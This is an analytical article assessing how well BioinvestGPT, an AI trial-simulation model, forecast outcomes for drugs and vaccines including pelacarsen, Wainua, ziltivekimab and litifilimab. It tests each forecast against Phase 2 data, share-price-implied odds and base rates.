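The variation is real and large. Apo(a) contains a chain of loop-shaped segments called kringles. One of them, kringle IV type 2, repeats anywhere from a handful of times to more than forty, depending on which versions of the LPA gene a person inherits. As in myotonic dystrophy, people differ in how often a stretch of DNA repeats, but this repeat is in the part of the gene that codes for protein, so more copies make a longer protein. Liver cells release short apo(a) more readily than long apo(a), so people with few repeats tend to have many small particles.

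It is odd that this is missing from a model that, by the company's description, starts from DNA. The repeat is the best-known feature of the LPA gene and a main reason people's Lp(a) levels differ. The cause may be technical, since ordinary sequencing reads DNA in short pieces and is bad at counting long runs of near-identical repeats.

Leaving out particle size could have upset the forecast in several places, and the published data bear on most of them.

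One is the conversion of units. Lp(a) particles differ in size, so the same weight of Lp(a) can mean different numbers of particles in different people. Moreira and colleagues note that no single conversion fits everyone, and that HORIZON was the only one of the five big Lp(a) trials to set its entry level by weight. But the resulting error is too small to explain the wrong forecast. *Treatment of Lp(a)*, for example, equates 70 mg/dL with 175 nmol/L instead of 149. At that rate, the drug's effect comes to 68 mg/dL and the predicted reduction in risk to 33%.

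Apo(a) size doesn't seem to have affected how well pelacarsen lowered Lp(a). According to *Lipoprotein(a) and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, the drug works regardless of a patient's LPA variants and apo(a) sizes. In any case, HORIZON measured the fall in Lp(a) directly.

The remaining possibility is that some sizes of apo(a) do more damage than others, so that removing the less harmful sizes achieves little. Geneticists had disagreed about this for years. *Apolipoprotein(a) isoform size, lipoprotein(a) concentration, and coronary artery disease* (Saleheen and colleagues, 2017) found that smaller apo(a) raised coronary risk independently of Lp(a) level. *Lipoprotein(a) Concentration and Risks of Cardiovascular Disease and Diabetes* (Gudbjartsson and colleagues, 2019) found that size did not help predict risk in Icelanders after accounting for the number of Lp(a) particles.

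Even if Saleheen and colleagues are right, particle size would not easily explain HORIZON's result. If pelacarsen gave the full 38% reduction to patients with one size of particle and did nothing for the rest, no more than about a quarter of participants could have benefited, because the confidence interval allows an overall reduction of at most 10%. But HORIZON admitted only people with high Lp(a), who mostly have small particles, so if small particles are the dangerous ones, the entry criteria favoured the drug. Patients above 90 mg/dL, who probably had even more small particles, got no benefit either.

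Lovetrue gave his explanation by 7 October, a month before the investigators presented the full results, when little was public except that Lp(a) had fallen and the trial had failed. Almost any change to the model that weakens the link between Lp(a) and heart attacks would turn a forecast of success into one of failure, and a single failed trial isn't enough to tell which change is right. The model may have been wrong to leave out particle size, but nothing in the trial data so far suggests that particle size explains the failure, and Campbell's account of the results doesn't break down events by particle size.

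Such a breakdown would be a fair test. If the investigators measured apo(a) size in participants' blood samples, they could check whether pelacarsen prevented events in people with one size and not another. BioinvestGPT could also publish its corrected model's forecasts for the remaining Lp(a) trials, including the predicted benefit for each particle size. Amgen's trial of olpasiran in 7,297 patients should finish in March 2028, and Eli Lilly's trial of lepodisiran in 17,300 patients should finish a year later.

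### What cardiologists think happened

Cardiologists have mostly proposed other explanations. Almudena Castro, of La Paz University Hospital in Madrid, thinks patients received the drug too late. She said in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it at 60, when plaque has already formed and the arteries are already damaged. HORIZON's investigators made a similar suggestion and added that strict control of other risk factors may have left the drug little to improve.

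Late treatment may be part of the explanation, but it seems insufficient on its own, because LDL-lowering drugs are also given late and they work. The genetic estimate for LDL from Burgess and colleagues implies that a lifelong reduction of 38 mg/dL should lower coronary risk by about 45%. In Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, Kausik Ray of Imperial College London puts the benefit of the same reduction in drug trials at 22%. Late treatment with LDL drugs therefore achieves roughly two fifths of the lifelong effect, measured on the logarithmic scale, where such effects add up. If Lp(a) behaved the same way, pelacarsen would have reduced risk by about 18%, and HORIZON would have had an 87% chance of detecting that reduction.

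The harm from Lp(a) would then have to be much less reversible than the harm from LDL, or happen in some other way. Ray similarly says that Lp(a) "clearly can't behave like LDL cholesterol". He still believes that it causes heart disease, but suggests that it may affect how stable plaque is rather than how much builds up. He also wonders whether patients need higher starting levels, longer treatment or poorly controlled risk factors before they benefit. The result in people above 90 mg/dL is some evidence against the need for higher starting levels.

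A more radical possibility is that Lp(a) is partly a marker of damage that arteries have already suffered, and not the main cause of the next heart attack. Moreira and colleagues mention this reading, which would reopen the question that the genetic studies appeared to have settled. Others ask whether the drug didn't lower Lp(a) enough, and European Biotechnology's *Novartis’ Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* leaves that possibility open. Newer drugs have lowered Lp(a) by more than 90% in early trials. But going from a 78% reduction to a 95% reduction adds only about a fifth to the fall in Lp(a), so this would matter only if the harm persists until Lp(a) is nearly gone.

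The cardiologists also offered these explanations only after the result, which they had foreseen no better than BioinvestGPT had. But trials already under way will test several of their explanations. Amgen is testing olpasiran in about 11,000 people with high Lp(a) who have never had a heart attack or stroke, and the trial should finish in October 2031. If Castro is right about timing, that trial is more likely to succeed than HORIZON was.

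### Wrong along with everyone else

Heart doctors widely expected pelacarsen to work, as Vohnoutka (2026) wrote in *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks*. Fidler (2026), in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class*, described the failure as a surprise, and the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) called the result unexpected. BioinvestGPT's forecast was wrong in the same way, as one would expect of a mechanistic model, because people supply its biological steps. When most experts are wrong about the rate at which Lp(a) causes heart attacks, a modeller is likely to use the same wrong rate for every virtual patient.

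This limits what a drugmaker can gain from such a forecast. Novartis already expected pelacarsen to work, for much the same reasons that would lead a model to predict success. A simulation had little chance of catching a false belief that its builders shared, though it could still have caught a mistake in the dose or the number of patients, since that only required combining known facts correctly.

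The risk figure didn't have to come from genetics. Studies that followed people after a heart attack had less encouraging results, and such people made up three quarters of HORIZON's participants. Gogan and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 30,027 of these patients that found only a modest link between Lp(a) and later events. In several of the studies, the link came largely from repeat procedures to open arteries and was less consistent for new heart attacks and deaths. A modeller who took these results into account might have given a 30% chance that lowering Lp(a) does nothing for such patients, and otherwise used half the genetic estimate. The forecast would then have been about a 68% chance of success (0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 2.5%).

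## Four forecasts counted as correct: two vaccines and two heart drugs

Six of BioinvestGPT's July forecasts could be checked by 7 October, when Beasley wrote about them, and she counted five as correct. One was the forecast for del-desiran. The other four predicted success for a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck and for Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine, a first failed trial for Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab, and "a weak clinical benefit" for Wainua, a heart drug from AstraZeneca and Ionis. Her story gives no probability, effect size or reason for any of these four.

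A correct forecast is evidence of special knowledge only if other people expected a different result. Earlier trials and analysts' comments partly show what people expected. So do share prices, because they move most when news surprises investors.

### A vaccine made for one patient at a time

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, often comes back after surgeons remove it. Moderna and Merck designed intismeran autogene to prevent that. Moderna compares the DNA of a patient's tumour with that of the patient's healthy cells to find mutations that only the tumour has. It then makes messenger RNA that encodes up to 34 protein fragments altered by those mutations. The patient's cells use the RNA to make the fragments, which trains the immune system to attack any remaining cancer cells that carry them.

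The Phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, enrolled 1,137 patients and assigned two to the vaccine group for every one in the comparison group (Space Daily, *Merck and Moderna's individualised mRNA melanoma vaccine*, 2026). Both groups got Keytruda, a Merck drug that keeps tumours from switching off immune cells. Surgeons had completely removed each patient's stage IIB to IV melanoma (Steinzor, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, 2026). The primary endpoint was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died.

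The companies announced on 19 August 2026 that the trial had succeeded, but they gave no figures until 22 October. After two years, an estimated 82.2% of vaccinated patients were alive and free of recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those on Keytruda alone, according to EconoTimes' *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death* (2026). The hazard ratio was 0.58 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The trial clearly succeeded, as BioinvestGPT had forecast it would.

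But the published evidence already pointed to success. A Phase 2 trial had found a 44% reduction in risk, according to AiSeek's *Moderna and Merck report a 42% lower relative risk of recurrence* (2026). INTerpath-001's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.13 on the log hazard ratio. If the Phase 2 figure was accurate, a trial that precise had a better than 99% chance of success. Small trials tend to overestimate effects, but even if the true effect was only half as large on the log scale (a 25% reduction), the chance of success was still about 60%.

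Investors were much more doubtful. KSL's *Moderna, Merck vaccine cuts recurrence and spread of melanoma* reported that Moderna's shares rose by as much as 160% on the August announcement. If shares would rise by *u* on success and fall by *d* on failure, their price before the result is fair when the chance of success is *d*/(*u* + *d*). With a rise of 160%, that chance is at most 38%, even if failure would have made the shares worthless. If the shares would have fallen by 30% on failure, it is only 16%. The day's peak probably overstates the lasting gain, but with a gain of 100% the chance would still be at most 50%.

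BioinvestGPT's forecast was therefore contrary to what the share price implied and consistent with the Phase 2 result. The forecast was sound, but it isn't much evidence that the simulation works, because someone who had read only the Phase 2 result could have made the same one.

This vaccine would also be unusually hard to simulate from DNA. The model would need each virtual patient's tumour mutations as well as their inherited genome, and a rule for how strongly the immune system responds to each fragment. If BioinvestGPT has such a rule, it could have forecast the size of the benefit, which would have been a much harder test.

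### Thirty-one strains of pneumococcus

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, blood infections and meningitis. Its many strains have different sugar coats, and a vaccine mostly protects against the strains whose sugars it contains. Vaxcyte designed VAX-31 to cover 31 strains, more than either of its main rivals, Pfizer's Prevnar 20 and Merck's Capvaxive.

In OPUS-1, the first of three Phase 3 trials, the company compared VAX-31 with both rivals in adults aged 50 or over. Serious pneumococcal disease is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to count cases, so such trials measure antibodies in the blood instead. For strains the older vaccines already cover, the new one has to be non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

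The same result can pass or fail depending on the margin. In an invented example, antibody levels against one strain are 0.75 times as high with the new vaccine as with the old one, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.94. The new vaccine passes if the whole interval must be above 0.5, but fails if it must be above 0.67.

On 5 October 2026 Vaxcyte announced that VAX-31 had met all its main efficacy objectives. Fidler (2026) reported in *Vaxcyte skyrockets on ‘near best-case’ pneumococcal vaccine data* that the vaccine matched the existing vaccines on 28 strains and was superior on three that Vaxcyte calls unique. Under a stricter statistical threshold, it was inferior to Capvaxive on two strains.

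The result beat Wall Street's expectations and the shares soared. Investors were probably surprised more by how few strains were weak than by the success itself, so the rise is weak evidence that BioinvestGPT had seen something they had missed. VAX-31 is a broader version of a kind of vaccine that already works. Early and late trials of such vaccines also both measure antibodies, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess whether a change in a blood marker will prevent heart attacks or relieve a stiff hand.

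A forecast of success was therefore fairly safe. It would have been stronger evidence of BioinvestGPT's skill if it had named, in July, the two strains on which VAX-31 would lag behind Capvaxive. It is also unclear whether the forecast covers the two Phase 3 trials still to come.

### Ziltivekimab and inflamed arteries

Ziltivekimab is an antibody that blocks interleukin-6 (IL-6), a protein that promotes inflammation. Inflammation seems to contribute to heart disease, so Novo Nordisk hoped that blocking IL-6 would prevent heart attacks and strokes.

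The company tested this in a trial called ZEUS. More than 6,300 people with artery disease, chronic kidney disease and signs of inflammation in their blood got a monthly injection of ziltivekimab or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. The primary endpoint was the time to a first non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke or death from cardiovascular disease.

On 31 July 2026 Novo Nordisk announced a hazard ratio of 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. Ziltivekimab reduced inflammation as expected, but this did not reduce the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. More people on the drug than on placebo had serious infections.

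ZEUS was large enough to rule out the benefits that investors cared about. Analysts at Jefferies had thought the drug would have commercial potential if it cut risk by at least 20%, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. BMO Capital Markets had said a cut of about 15% could count as a good result if the drug was safe. The confidence interval allows a reduction of at most 12%. BioinvestGPT was therefore right about the drug as well as the trial result, because the drug does little or nothing for the heart in these patients.

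Hopes for the drug had been high before it failed, according to Wallstreetcn. Osborne reported in *Cronus onus* that Novo's US-listed shares closed at $47.08 on the day of the failure, down $4.54, or nearly 9%. Shares in other companies with drugs against inflammation also fell, according to Gardner (2026) in *Novo setback casts doubt on a new way to treat heart disease*.

But a large fall can mean that investors thought success likely, or that they thought it unlikely but very valuable. If success would have raised Novo's shares by only 5%, the formula used above for Moderna gives a 64% chance of success before the announcement. If it would have raised them by 20%, the formula gives 31%. People hoped for a different result from the one forecast, but they may not have thought the forecast result unlikely.

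Like pelacarsen, ziltivekimab changed its blood marker but not patients' risk. Yet BioinvestGPT forecast failure for ziltivekimab and success for pelacarsen. The reason for the difference would be useful to know, because if the forecast relied on a specific fact about IL-6 that makes blocking it useless in these patients, that fact would also matter for Novo's two other large trials of the drug. HERMES is testing it in heart failure and ARTEMIS after a heart attack, and Novo expects both results in the first half of 2027.

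Beasley's phrase "the first failed trial" could imply that BioinvestGPT expects those trials to fail too. The company has since given the Swedish newspaper Dagens Industri its forecasts for ten upcoming trials at seven Nordic drugmakers, including Novo Nordisk, according to Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026).

### Wainua, a second drug for the same protein

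Wainua, also called eplontersen, is an antisense drug like pelacarsen, but it targets transthyretin, a protein that the liver releases into the blood. In transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, this protein comes apart, misfolds and builds up in the heart muscle, so the heart stiffens and gradually fails. Many patients already take a stabiliser, usually tafamidis, which holds the protein together. Wainua instead reduces the amount of the protein.

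AstraZeneca and Ionis tested Wainua in CARDIO-TTRansform, a trial of 1,432 patients at 130 sites in 20 countries. Patients got an injection of Wainua or a placebo every four weeks for 140 weeks, in addition to their usual treatment, and 57% were on a stabiliser from the start. The primary endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths with cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure. It included repeat events, so three such hospital stays by one patient counted as three events.

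The trial missed this endpoint, as AstraZeneca announced on 9 July 2026 in its *Update on CARDIO-TTRansform Phase III trial*. Fontana and Masri (2026) published the figures on 28 August in the New England Journal of Medicine, with 381 events in the Wainua arm and 392 in the placebo arm. The rate ratio, adjusted for how ill patients were at the start and how long researchers followed them, was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.09). Wainua had lowered transthyretin by about 70%.

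*AstraZeneca, Ionis drug fails big heart disease study in major setback* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the failure surprised Wall Street analysts. BioWorld also called it unexpected, and reported that AstraZeneca's shares fell by 9.5% that morning and Ionis's by more than 19% before the US market opened. There were good reasons for optimism, because Wainua had already slowed the nerve damage caused by transthyretin, and vutrisiran, which also cuts production of the protein, had worked in a similar heart trial, HELIOS-B. A forecast that Wainua would do badly in July 2026 clearly went against common opinion.

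Stabilisers may explain much of the result. Among patients not taking a stabiliser at the start, those on Wainua had 29% fewer events than those on placebo (rate ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.93). Among patients already taking one, those on Wainua had 14% more events than those on placebo (rate ratio 1.14, interval 0.85 to 1.53). BioCentury's *Can silencers add benefit in ATTR-CM?* (2026) describes the second result as a worse outcome from adding Wainua to a stabiliser, but a rate ratio of 1, meaning no difference, is well within the interval.

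If Wainua worked equally well in both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The investigators compared subgroups in seven different ways, so the gap is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. But they had chosen patients on stabilisers for a separate test before the trial ended. It is also plausible that lowering the supply of the protein adds little when a stabiliser already keeps most of it from misfolding.

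A mechanistic model should be good at predicting this kind of overlap, since both drugs act on the same chain of steps. If BioinvestGPT predicted a weak average benefit because it expected Wainua to help only patients not taking a stabiliser, that would be the most impressive forecast of the six. But a forecaster with generally modest expectations for the drug could have used the same three words.

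### What would have counted as wrong?

The forecast of "a weak clinical benefit" could mean that the trial would miss its endpoint, or that the effect would be small whether or not the trial met its endpoint. The table applies both readings to several possible results of CARDIO-TTRansform. The second column uses the trial's actual precision, at which a reduction of about 18% or more would have been statistically significant.

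| Events on Wainua compared with placebo | Endpoint met? | If "weak benefit" meant a miss | If it meant a small effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% fewer | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 20% fewer | Yes, narrowly | Wrong | Arguably right |
| 11% fewer (the actual result) | No | Right | Right, but unproven |
| No difference | No | Right | Wrong |

Only a large benefit would have made the forecast wrong on both readings, so a forecaster who can choose the reading afterwards can claim to be right about almost any other result. The Polish newspaper Puls Biznesu wrote that Reuters had confirmed five of the six forecasts, but Beasley gave her count without a scoring rule, and the Wainua forecast can't be confirmed without one.

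The actual result is consistent with a small effect but doesn't establish one. The confidence interval runs from a 27% reduction in events to a 9% increase. The investigators had planned for an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, but the width of the interval implies the real chance was only about 59%. Wainua could have a respectable benefit that the trial missed. If so, a forecast of a weak benefit would be wrong about the drug.

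The secondary endpoints complicate the result because they favoured Wainua. After 140 weeks, the distance patients could walk in six minutes had fallen by 47 metres on placebo and by only about 28 metres on Wainua. On a 100-point scale of health and quality of life, placebo patients lost 9.4 points and Wainua patients lost 5.4. Under the trial's plan, these comparisons no longer counted as formal tests once the primary endpoint had failed. But the confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero by a wide margin, and a patient might value being able to walk about 20 metres further.

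Fewer patients also died on Wainua than on placebo, 111 against 130. The investigators attributed 85 deaths on Wainua and 86 on placebo to cardiovascular causes, so nearly all of the difference came from other deaths, about 26 against 44. A drug that protects the heart has no obvious way to prevent those deaths, so the difference seems more likely to be due to chance.

The European Society of Cardiology (2026) summarised these data as showing no overall difference in cardiovascular deaths and events, while Steinzor (2026) put the slower decline in the headline, *Eplontersen Misses ATTR-CM End Point, Shows Less Functional Decline*. The first summary supports BioinvestGPT's forecast if "weak" meant failure, and the second does if it meant a small but real effect, though the company can't have meant both.

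BioinvestGPT could have avoided the problem by forecasting the size of the effect, for example that Wainua would cut events by 10%. A trial as precise as CARDIO-TTRansform would miss an effect of that size about 82% of the time, so the forecast would also have implied a probability for the verdict. Anyone could then have scored both numbers against the published result. The detailed analyses that the company gave Reuters may contain figures like these, and publishing them would show which meaning it intended.

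### Dates and expectations

According to Beasley, the company shared all four forecasts before the results were known. The melanoma and Vaxcyte announcements came in August and October, after any forecast made in July. Novo Nordisk announced the ZEUS result on July 31, so a July forecast would have to date from the first thirty days of the month to precede it.

The exact date matters most for the Wainua forecast, but Beasley gives only the month, July. AstraZeneca announced the failure on 9 July, so the prediction would count as a forecast only if it was made in the first eight days of the month. The last patients had joined the trial in July 2023 and would have completed their 140 weeks by about the beginning of April 2026. The outcome was therefore fixed by July, although probably only a few people at the companies knew it, if anyone did.

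BioinvestGPT departed most clearly from what people expected or hoped in its forecasts for Wainua and ziltivekimab. The surprise over Wainua is well documented, but the forecast is vague. BioinvestGPT made a clear forecast for ziltivekimab, though nobody seems to have published odds to judge it against.

| Product | Forecast in July | Prior expectation | Result | How clear is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
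| Melanoma vaccine | Success | Phase 2 trial pointed to success; share price implied doubt | 19 August: endpoint met; risk later put at 42% lower | Clear |
| VAX-31 | Success | Probably success, with more weak strains | 5 October: all main objectives met | Clear for OPUS-1; two trials still to come |
| Ziltivekimab | Failure of the first trial | High hopes, odds unknown | 31 July: no benefit, hazard ratio 0.99 | Clear |
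| Wainua | "A weak clinical benefit" | Success | 9 July: endpoint missed; rate ratio later put at 0.89 | Right if it meant a miss; unproven if it meant a small effect |

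## Litifilimab and zasocitinib: forecasts published before the results

BioinvestGPT's first six forecasts became public in October 2026, after the trthe results of those trials were already available. The same Reuters story included forecasts for trials that had not yet reported results. According to Beasley, the company predicted that Biogen's litifilimab would fail in two Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, the most common form of the disease, and that Takeda's zasocitinib would fail in Phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. She expected the results before the end of the year.

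A forecast printed before the result is stronger evidence because the forecaster can no longer choose which forecasts to show. Someone who forecasts twelve trials by tossing a coin will get about six right, and can claim a perfect record by mentioning only those. BioinvestGPT can't have invented its July forecasts afterwards, because Reuters already had them, but readers had to rely on one journalist to know how many there were and how the company had worded them. After 7 October, the company could neither drop the litifilimab forecast nor reinterpret it. "Failure" is also a clearer prediction than "a weak clinical benefit".

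Publishing a forecast before the results doesn't rule out inside knowledge, but the dates make it unlikely here. The registry record for one of the lupus trials, in DataLookout's *A Study to Learn About the Safety of Litifilimab (BIIB059) Injections*, gave 27 September 2026 as the estimated completion date. Reuters printed the forecast ten days after that date, and Biogen announced the results almost ten weeks after it. When the forecast appeared, the outcome was probably nearly fixed, but Biogen had probably not analysed the data yet.

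### A brake on interferon

In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The systemic form can damage the joints, kidneys and heart. The cutaneous form causes rashes, sores and scars on the skin, and some patients have both.

Much of the inflammation in lupus involves type I interferon, a family of proteins that cells release when they detect a virus. Plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare kind of immune cell, can make very large amounts of it. In people with lupus, clumps of antibodies and the patient's own DNA or RNA activate these cells as a virus would. Litifilimab is an antibody that binds to BDCA2, a receptor on the cells' surface, which causes them to make less interferon. Patients get it as an injection under the skin once a month.

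Other cells also make type I interferon, and litifilimab doesn't act on them. Anifrolumab, an approved lupus drug, blocks the receptor through which cells respond to interferon, so it works regardless of which cells made the interferon. This is a biological reason to expect less from litifilimab in a disease that affects the whole body. Plasmacytoid dendritic cells gather in the rashes of lupus patients, so the drug had a better chance of working in the skin.

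### The results of 3 December

*Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) describes Biogen's three Phase 3 trials of litifilimab in detail.

| Trial | Form of lupus | Patients | Primary endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPAZ-1 | Systemic | 549 | SRI-4 at week 52 | Missed at both doses |
| TOPAZ-2 | Systemic | 561 | SRI-4 at week 52 | Missed at both doses |
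| AMETHYST | Cutaneous | 455 | CLASI-70 at week 24 | Met (p = 0.0001) |

Both endpoints sort patients into responders and non-responders. A patient counts as a responder on SRI-4 if their score on a checklist of lupus symptoms falls by at least four points, without a clear worsening in any organ or in the doctor's overall assessment. CLASI-70 requires an improvement of at least 70% in a skin disease score. The p-value in AMETHYST means that if the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large would arise about once in 10,000 trials.

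Biogen said that the TOPAZ trials showed "numerical trends" in the drug's favour and that more patients had responded to placebo than in LILAC, the earlier Phase 2 trial. The company did not release response rates by arm for any of the three trials.

BioinvestGPT's forecast was correct, which takes its count to seven out of eight, or six out of seven if the TOPAZ trials count as one. Counting them as one is more accurate because they were identical trials of the same drug. Suppose that, before the trials, litifilimab was equally likely to have no effect or to work well enough to give each trial an 84% chance of success. TOPAZ-1 would then have had about a 57% chance of failing. Once it had failed, TOPAZ-2 would have had an 86% chance of failing too, so forecasting the second result correctly took little extra skill.

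### Weak drug or strong placebo?

BioinvestGPT's stated reason was that its model showed both litifilimab and zasocitinib to be "suboptimal" for the patients in those trials. That word could describe almost any drug that fails, and the company used it for both an antibody in lupus and a pill in bowel disease. Biogen gave a more specific explanation, citing the placebo arm.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. The table shows the chance that one dose would beat placebo significantly. It uses invented response rates and assumes that each TOPAZ trial split its patients evenly between placebo and two doses, with about 183 in each arm.

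| Scenario | Respond on placebo | Respond on drug | Chance of a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company hoped for | 35% | 50% | 84% |
| Placebo response rises, drug response rises equally | 45% | 60% | 83% |
| Placebo response rises, drug helps the same share of the remaining patients | 45% | 58% | 69% |
| Placebo response rises, drug response stays the same | 45% | 50% | 16% |

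A higher placebo response hardly matters if the response to the drug rises with it. Even in the third scenario, both trials would miss only about 10% of the time. That rises to about 71% in the last scenario, where the drug adds very little to the improvement patients would have had without it. So Biogen's explanation works only if something kept the drug from helping many of the patients who didn't improve on their own.

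Steroids are one possible explanation. Patients in lupus trials, including those on placebo, usually keep taking their standard medicines. Diana Gallagher, who heads Biogen's clinical development in immunology, has said that steroid use in lupus trials varies between countries and investigators, according to MarketBeat. The plan for a trial of another lupus drug, dapirolizumab, specified how doctors should taper steroids. If doctors in the TOPAZ trials prescribed steroids generously, many patients who could have responded to litifilimab may have improved without it.

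The comparison with LILAC is weaker evidence than it sounds. A small Phase 2 trial can look good because its placebo patients happened to do badly, in which case a higher placebo response in the next trial is unsurprising. LILAC also measured a different outcome in systemic lupus, the number of inflamed joints at week 24.

The placebo response can determine whether a lupus trial succeeds. Steinzor (2026), in *Deucravacitinib Meets Primary End Point in 1 of 2 Phase 3 Lupus*, reported on a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks an enzyme that helps relay the interferon signal. The company ran two Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, both with SRI-4 at week 52 as the primary endpoint. One trial met the endpoint, and the other missed it because more patients responded to placebo, although the drug seemed to work about as well in both. Unless the trials' patients differed, a model that simulated only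 the drug's biology would have given the same forecast for both and been wrong about one.

Litifilimab is harder to excuse because it missed in both trials, though both doses did somewhat better than placebo each time. If the drug had no effect, all four comparisons would favour it about 11% of the time. The figure would be only 6% if the comparisons were independent, but the two doses in each trial share a placebo arm, so a placebo group that does badly by chance makes both look good. The drug may therefore have a small effect in systemic lupus, which "suboptimal" would describe fairly well.

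The success of AMETHYST is also consistent with litifilimab working better in some patients than in others. Beasley's story mentions that Biogen was studying the drug in another type of lupus, but gives no forecast for it. A forecast of success in skin lupus and failure in the other type would have shown that BioinvestGPT's model could distinguish between the two diseases.

The word "suboptimal" also raises the question of which patients the company simulated. Biogen's *Advancing Lupus Research Through Patient-First, Data-Driven Design* says that the TOPAZ participants reflected the US lupus population, in which women of colour are heavily represented. Most large genetic databases consist mainly of data from people of European descent, so a model that builds virtual patients from DNA could easily simulate the wrong population.

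Response rates from the TOPAZ trials would help distinguish between the explanations. If about the same share of patients responded to litifilimab as in LILAC, measured in the same way and at the same point, Biogen's account becomes more plausible. If a smaller share did, the placebo arm can't be the whole explanation.

### Was failure the easy guess?

Gallagher objected to the forecast before the results came out. She told Beasley that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, and that algorithms relying on historical data could therefore be prone to predicting a negative result.

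If most lupus drugs fail, a model that usually predicts failure will be right most of the time, even if it uses no information about the particular drug. It will also miss the drugs that work. BiopharmaWatch, a site for stock traders, gives a base rate of 26% for approval in litifilimab's field, so someone who predicted that none of these drugs would be approved would be right about three times in four. Litifilimab did fail, so Gallagher's point was a poor defence of the drug, but it is a good reason to give BioinvestGPT less credit for predicting the failure.

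Her objection applies less clearly to BioinvestGPT's method, since the company says it simulates biology. Not all algorithms lean towards failure in lupus, either. In February 2026 BiopharmaWatch's automated model gave litifilimab a 71% probability of approval in systemic lupus, with an adjusted figure of 41%, both well above the site's base rate.

Dapirolizumab is a better example for Gallagher. It did poorly in Phase 2, then succeeded in a Phase 3 lupus trial that a Stifel analyst called a "positive surprise", according to BioSpace's *Biogen, UCB Score Phase III Lupus Victory After Mid-Stage Stumble*. A model based on past lupus failures and the drug's own Phase 2 result would probably have predicted failure. Biogen and its partner UCB had planned for the risk of failure by running their Phase 3 trials one after the other. Biogen was "bolder with litifilimab", according to Fierce Biotech's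 *Biogen, UCB report phase 3 lupus win, justifying risky bet*, and ran that drug's late-stage trials at the same time. This saved years, but Biogen had paid for both TOPAZ trials before it learned that either had failed.

Analysts had been unsure that litifilimab would succeed in systemic lupus. William Blair's analysts thought it more likely to succeed in the skin form, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biogen’s litifilimab sparkles in midphase lupus trial, raising hopes for pivotal readout*. BMO Capital Markets had called systemic lupus hard to treat and Biogen's data mixed, though it was growing more hopeful. Bell (2026), in *Biogen’s closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials*, wrote that analysts had believed litifilimab could help Biogen's sales grow. None of these analysts published odds to compare the forecast against.

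William Blair's ranking did not require a simulation. *52-Week Litifilimab Data in Cutaneous Lupus Erythematosus* (Chasset, 2026) reported that the Phase 2 part of AMETHYST had 59 patients on litifilimab and 34 on placebo. By week 24, 21.7% of those on the drug had reached CLASI-70, compared with 5.8% on placebo. If those rates were accurate, a trial of 455 people split evenly would succeed more than 99% of the time. If the benefit were half as large, it would still succeed about 82% of the time. The skin trial also used an endpoint on which the drug had already done well, while the TOPAZ trials switched from joint counts to SRI-4.

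Biogen's share price also doesn't show how likely investors had thought litifilimab was to fail in systemic lupus. The shares fell by 5% on the news and then rose by nearly 15%, according to International Business Times' *Biogen Stock Jumps to Multiyear High as Skin Lupus Trial Win* (2026), but the price reflected two results at once. Investors had partly anticipated the failure in systemic lupus, and the success in skin lupus came early, since William Blair had expected that result in mid-2027.

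### Zasocitinib and the bowel

Zasocitinib is a daily pill that blocks tyrosine kinase 2 (TYK2), an enzyme inside immune cells. TYK2 helps relay certain immune signals from the cell's surface to the nucleus, where they switch on genes for inflammation. These signals include type I interferon and interleukin-23, which drives much of the inflammation in psoriasis. Deucravacitinib, the pill that succeeded in one lupus trial and failed in the other, blocks the same enzyme.

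Zasocitinib has succeeded in plaque psoriasis, a disease of red, scaly skin patches, and Takeda recently filed for US approval. Takeda is also running a Phase 3 trial in psoriatic arthritis. QuantHealth has also simulated trials in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, which are chronic inflammations of the bowel. Success in psoriasis doesn't reliably predict success in these diseases. Bristol Myers Squibb had already tested deucravacitinib in Phase 2 trials in both bowel diseases, and the drug missed the trials' main goals.

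However, antibodies that block interleukin-23 before it reaches the cell, such as risankizumab, work in both bowel diseases. Deucravacitinib may have failed because it didn't block enough of the signal at the doses tested, in which case a drug that inhibits TYK2 more completely could still succeed. BioinvestGPT's term "suboptimal" could mean either that the target is wrong or that the dose is too low, and a forecast that distinguished between them would be more useful.

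Takeda had not announced results from either bowel trial by early December 2026. If both fail, BioinvestGPT will deserve only modest credit, because 72% of all programmes fail to get through Phase 2 by Chancellor's figures, and deucravacitinib's record makes failure even more likely. Phase 2 trials often test several doses, and the printed forecast gives no rule for deciding whether a trial has failed if one dose works and another doesn't.

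Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, disagreed with the forecast. "I have immense confidence in this mechanism," he told Beasley, adding that AI was not close to making "definitive predictions". Takeda uses AI in other ways, and Plump said machine learning helped to "polish" the structure of the pill.

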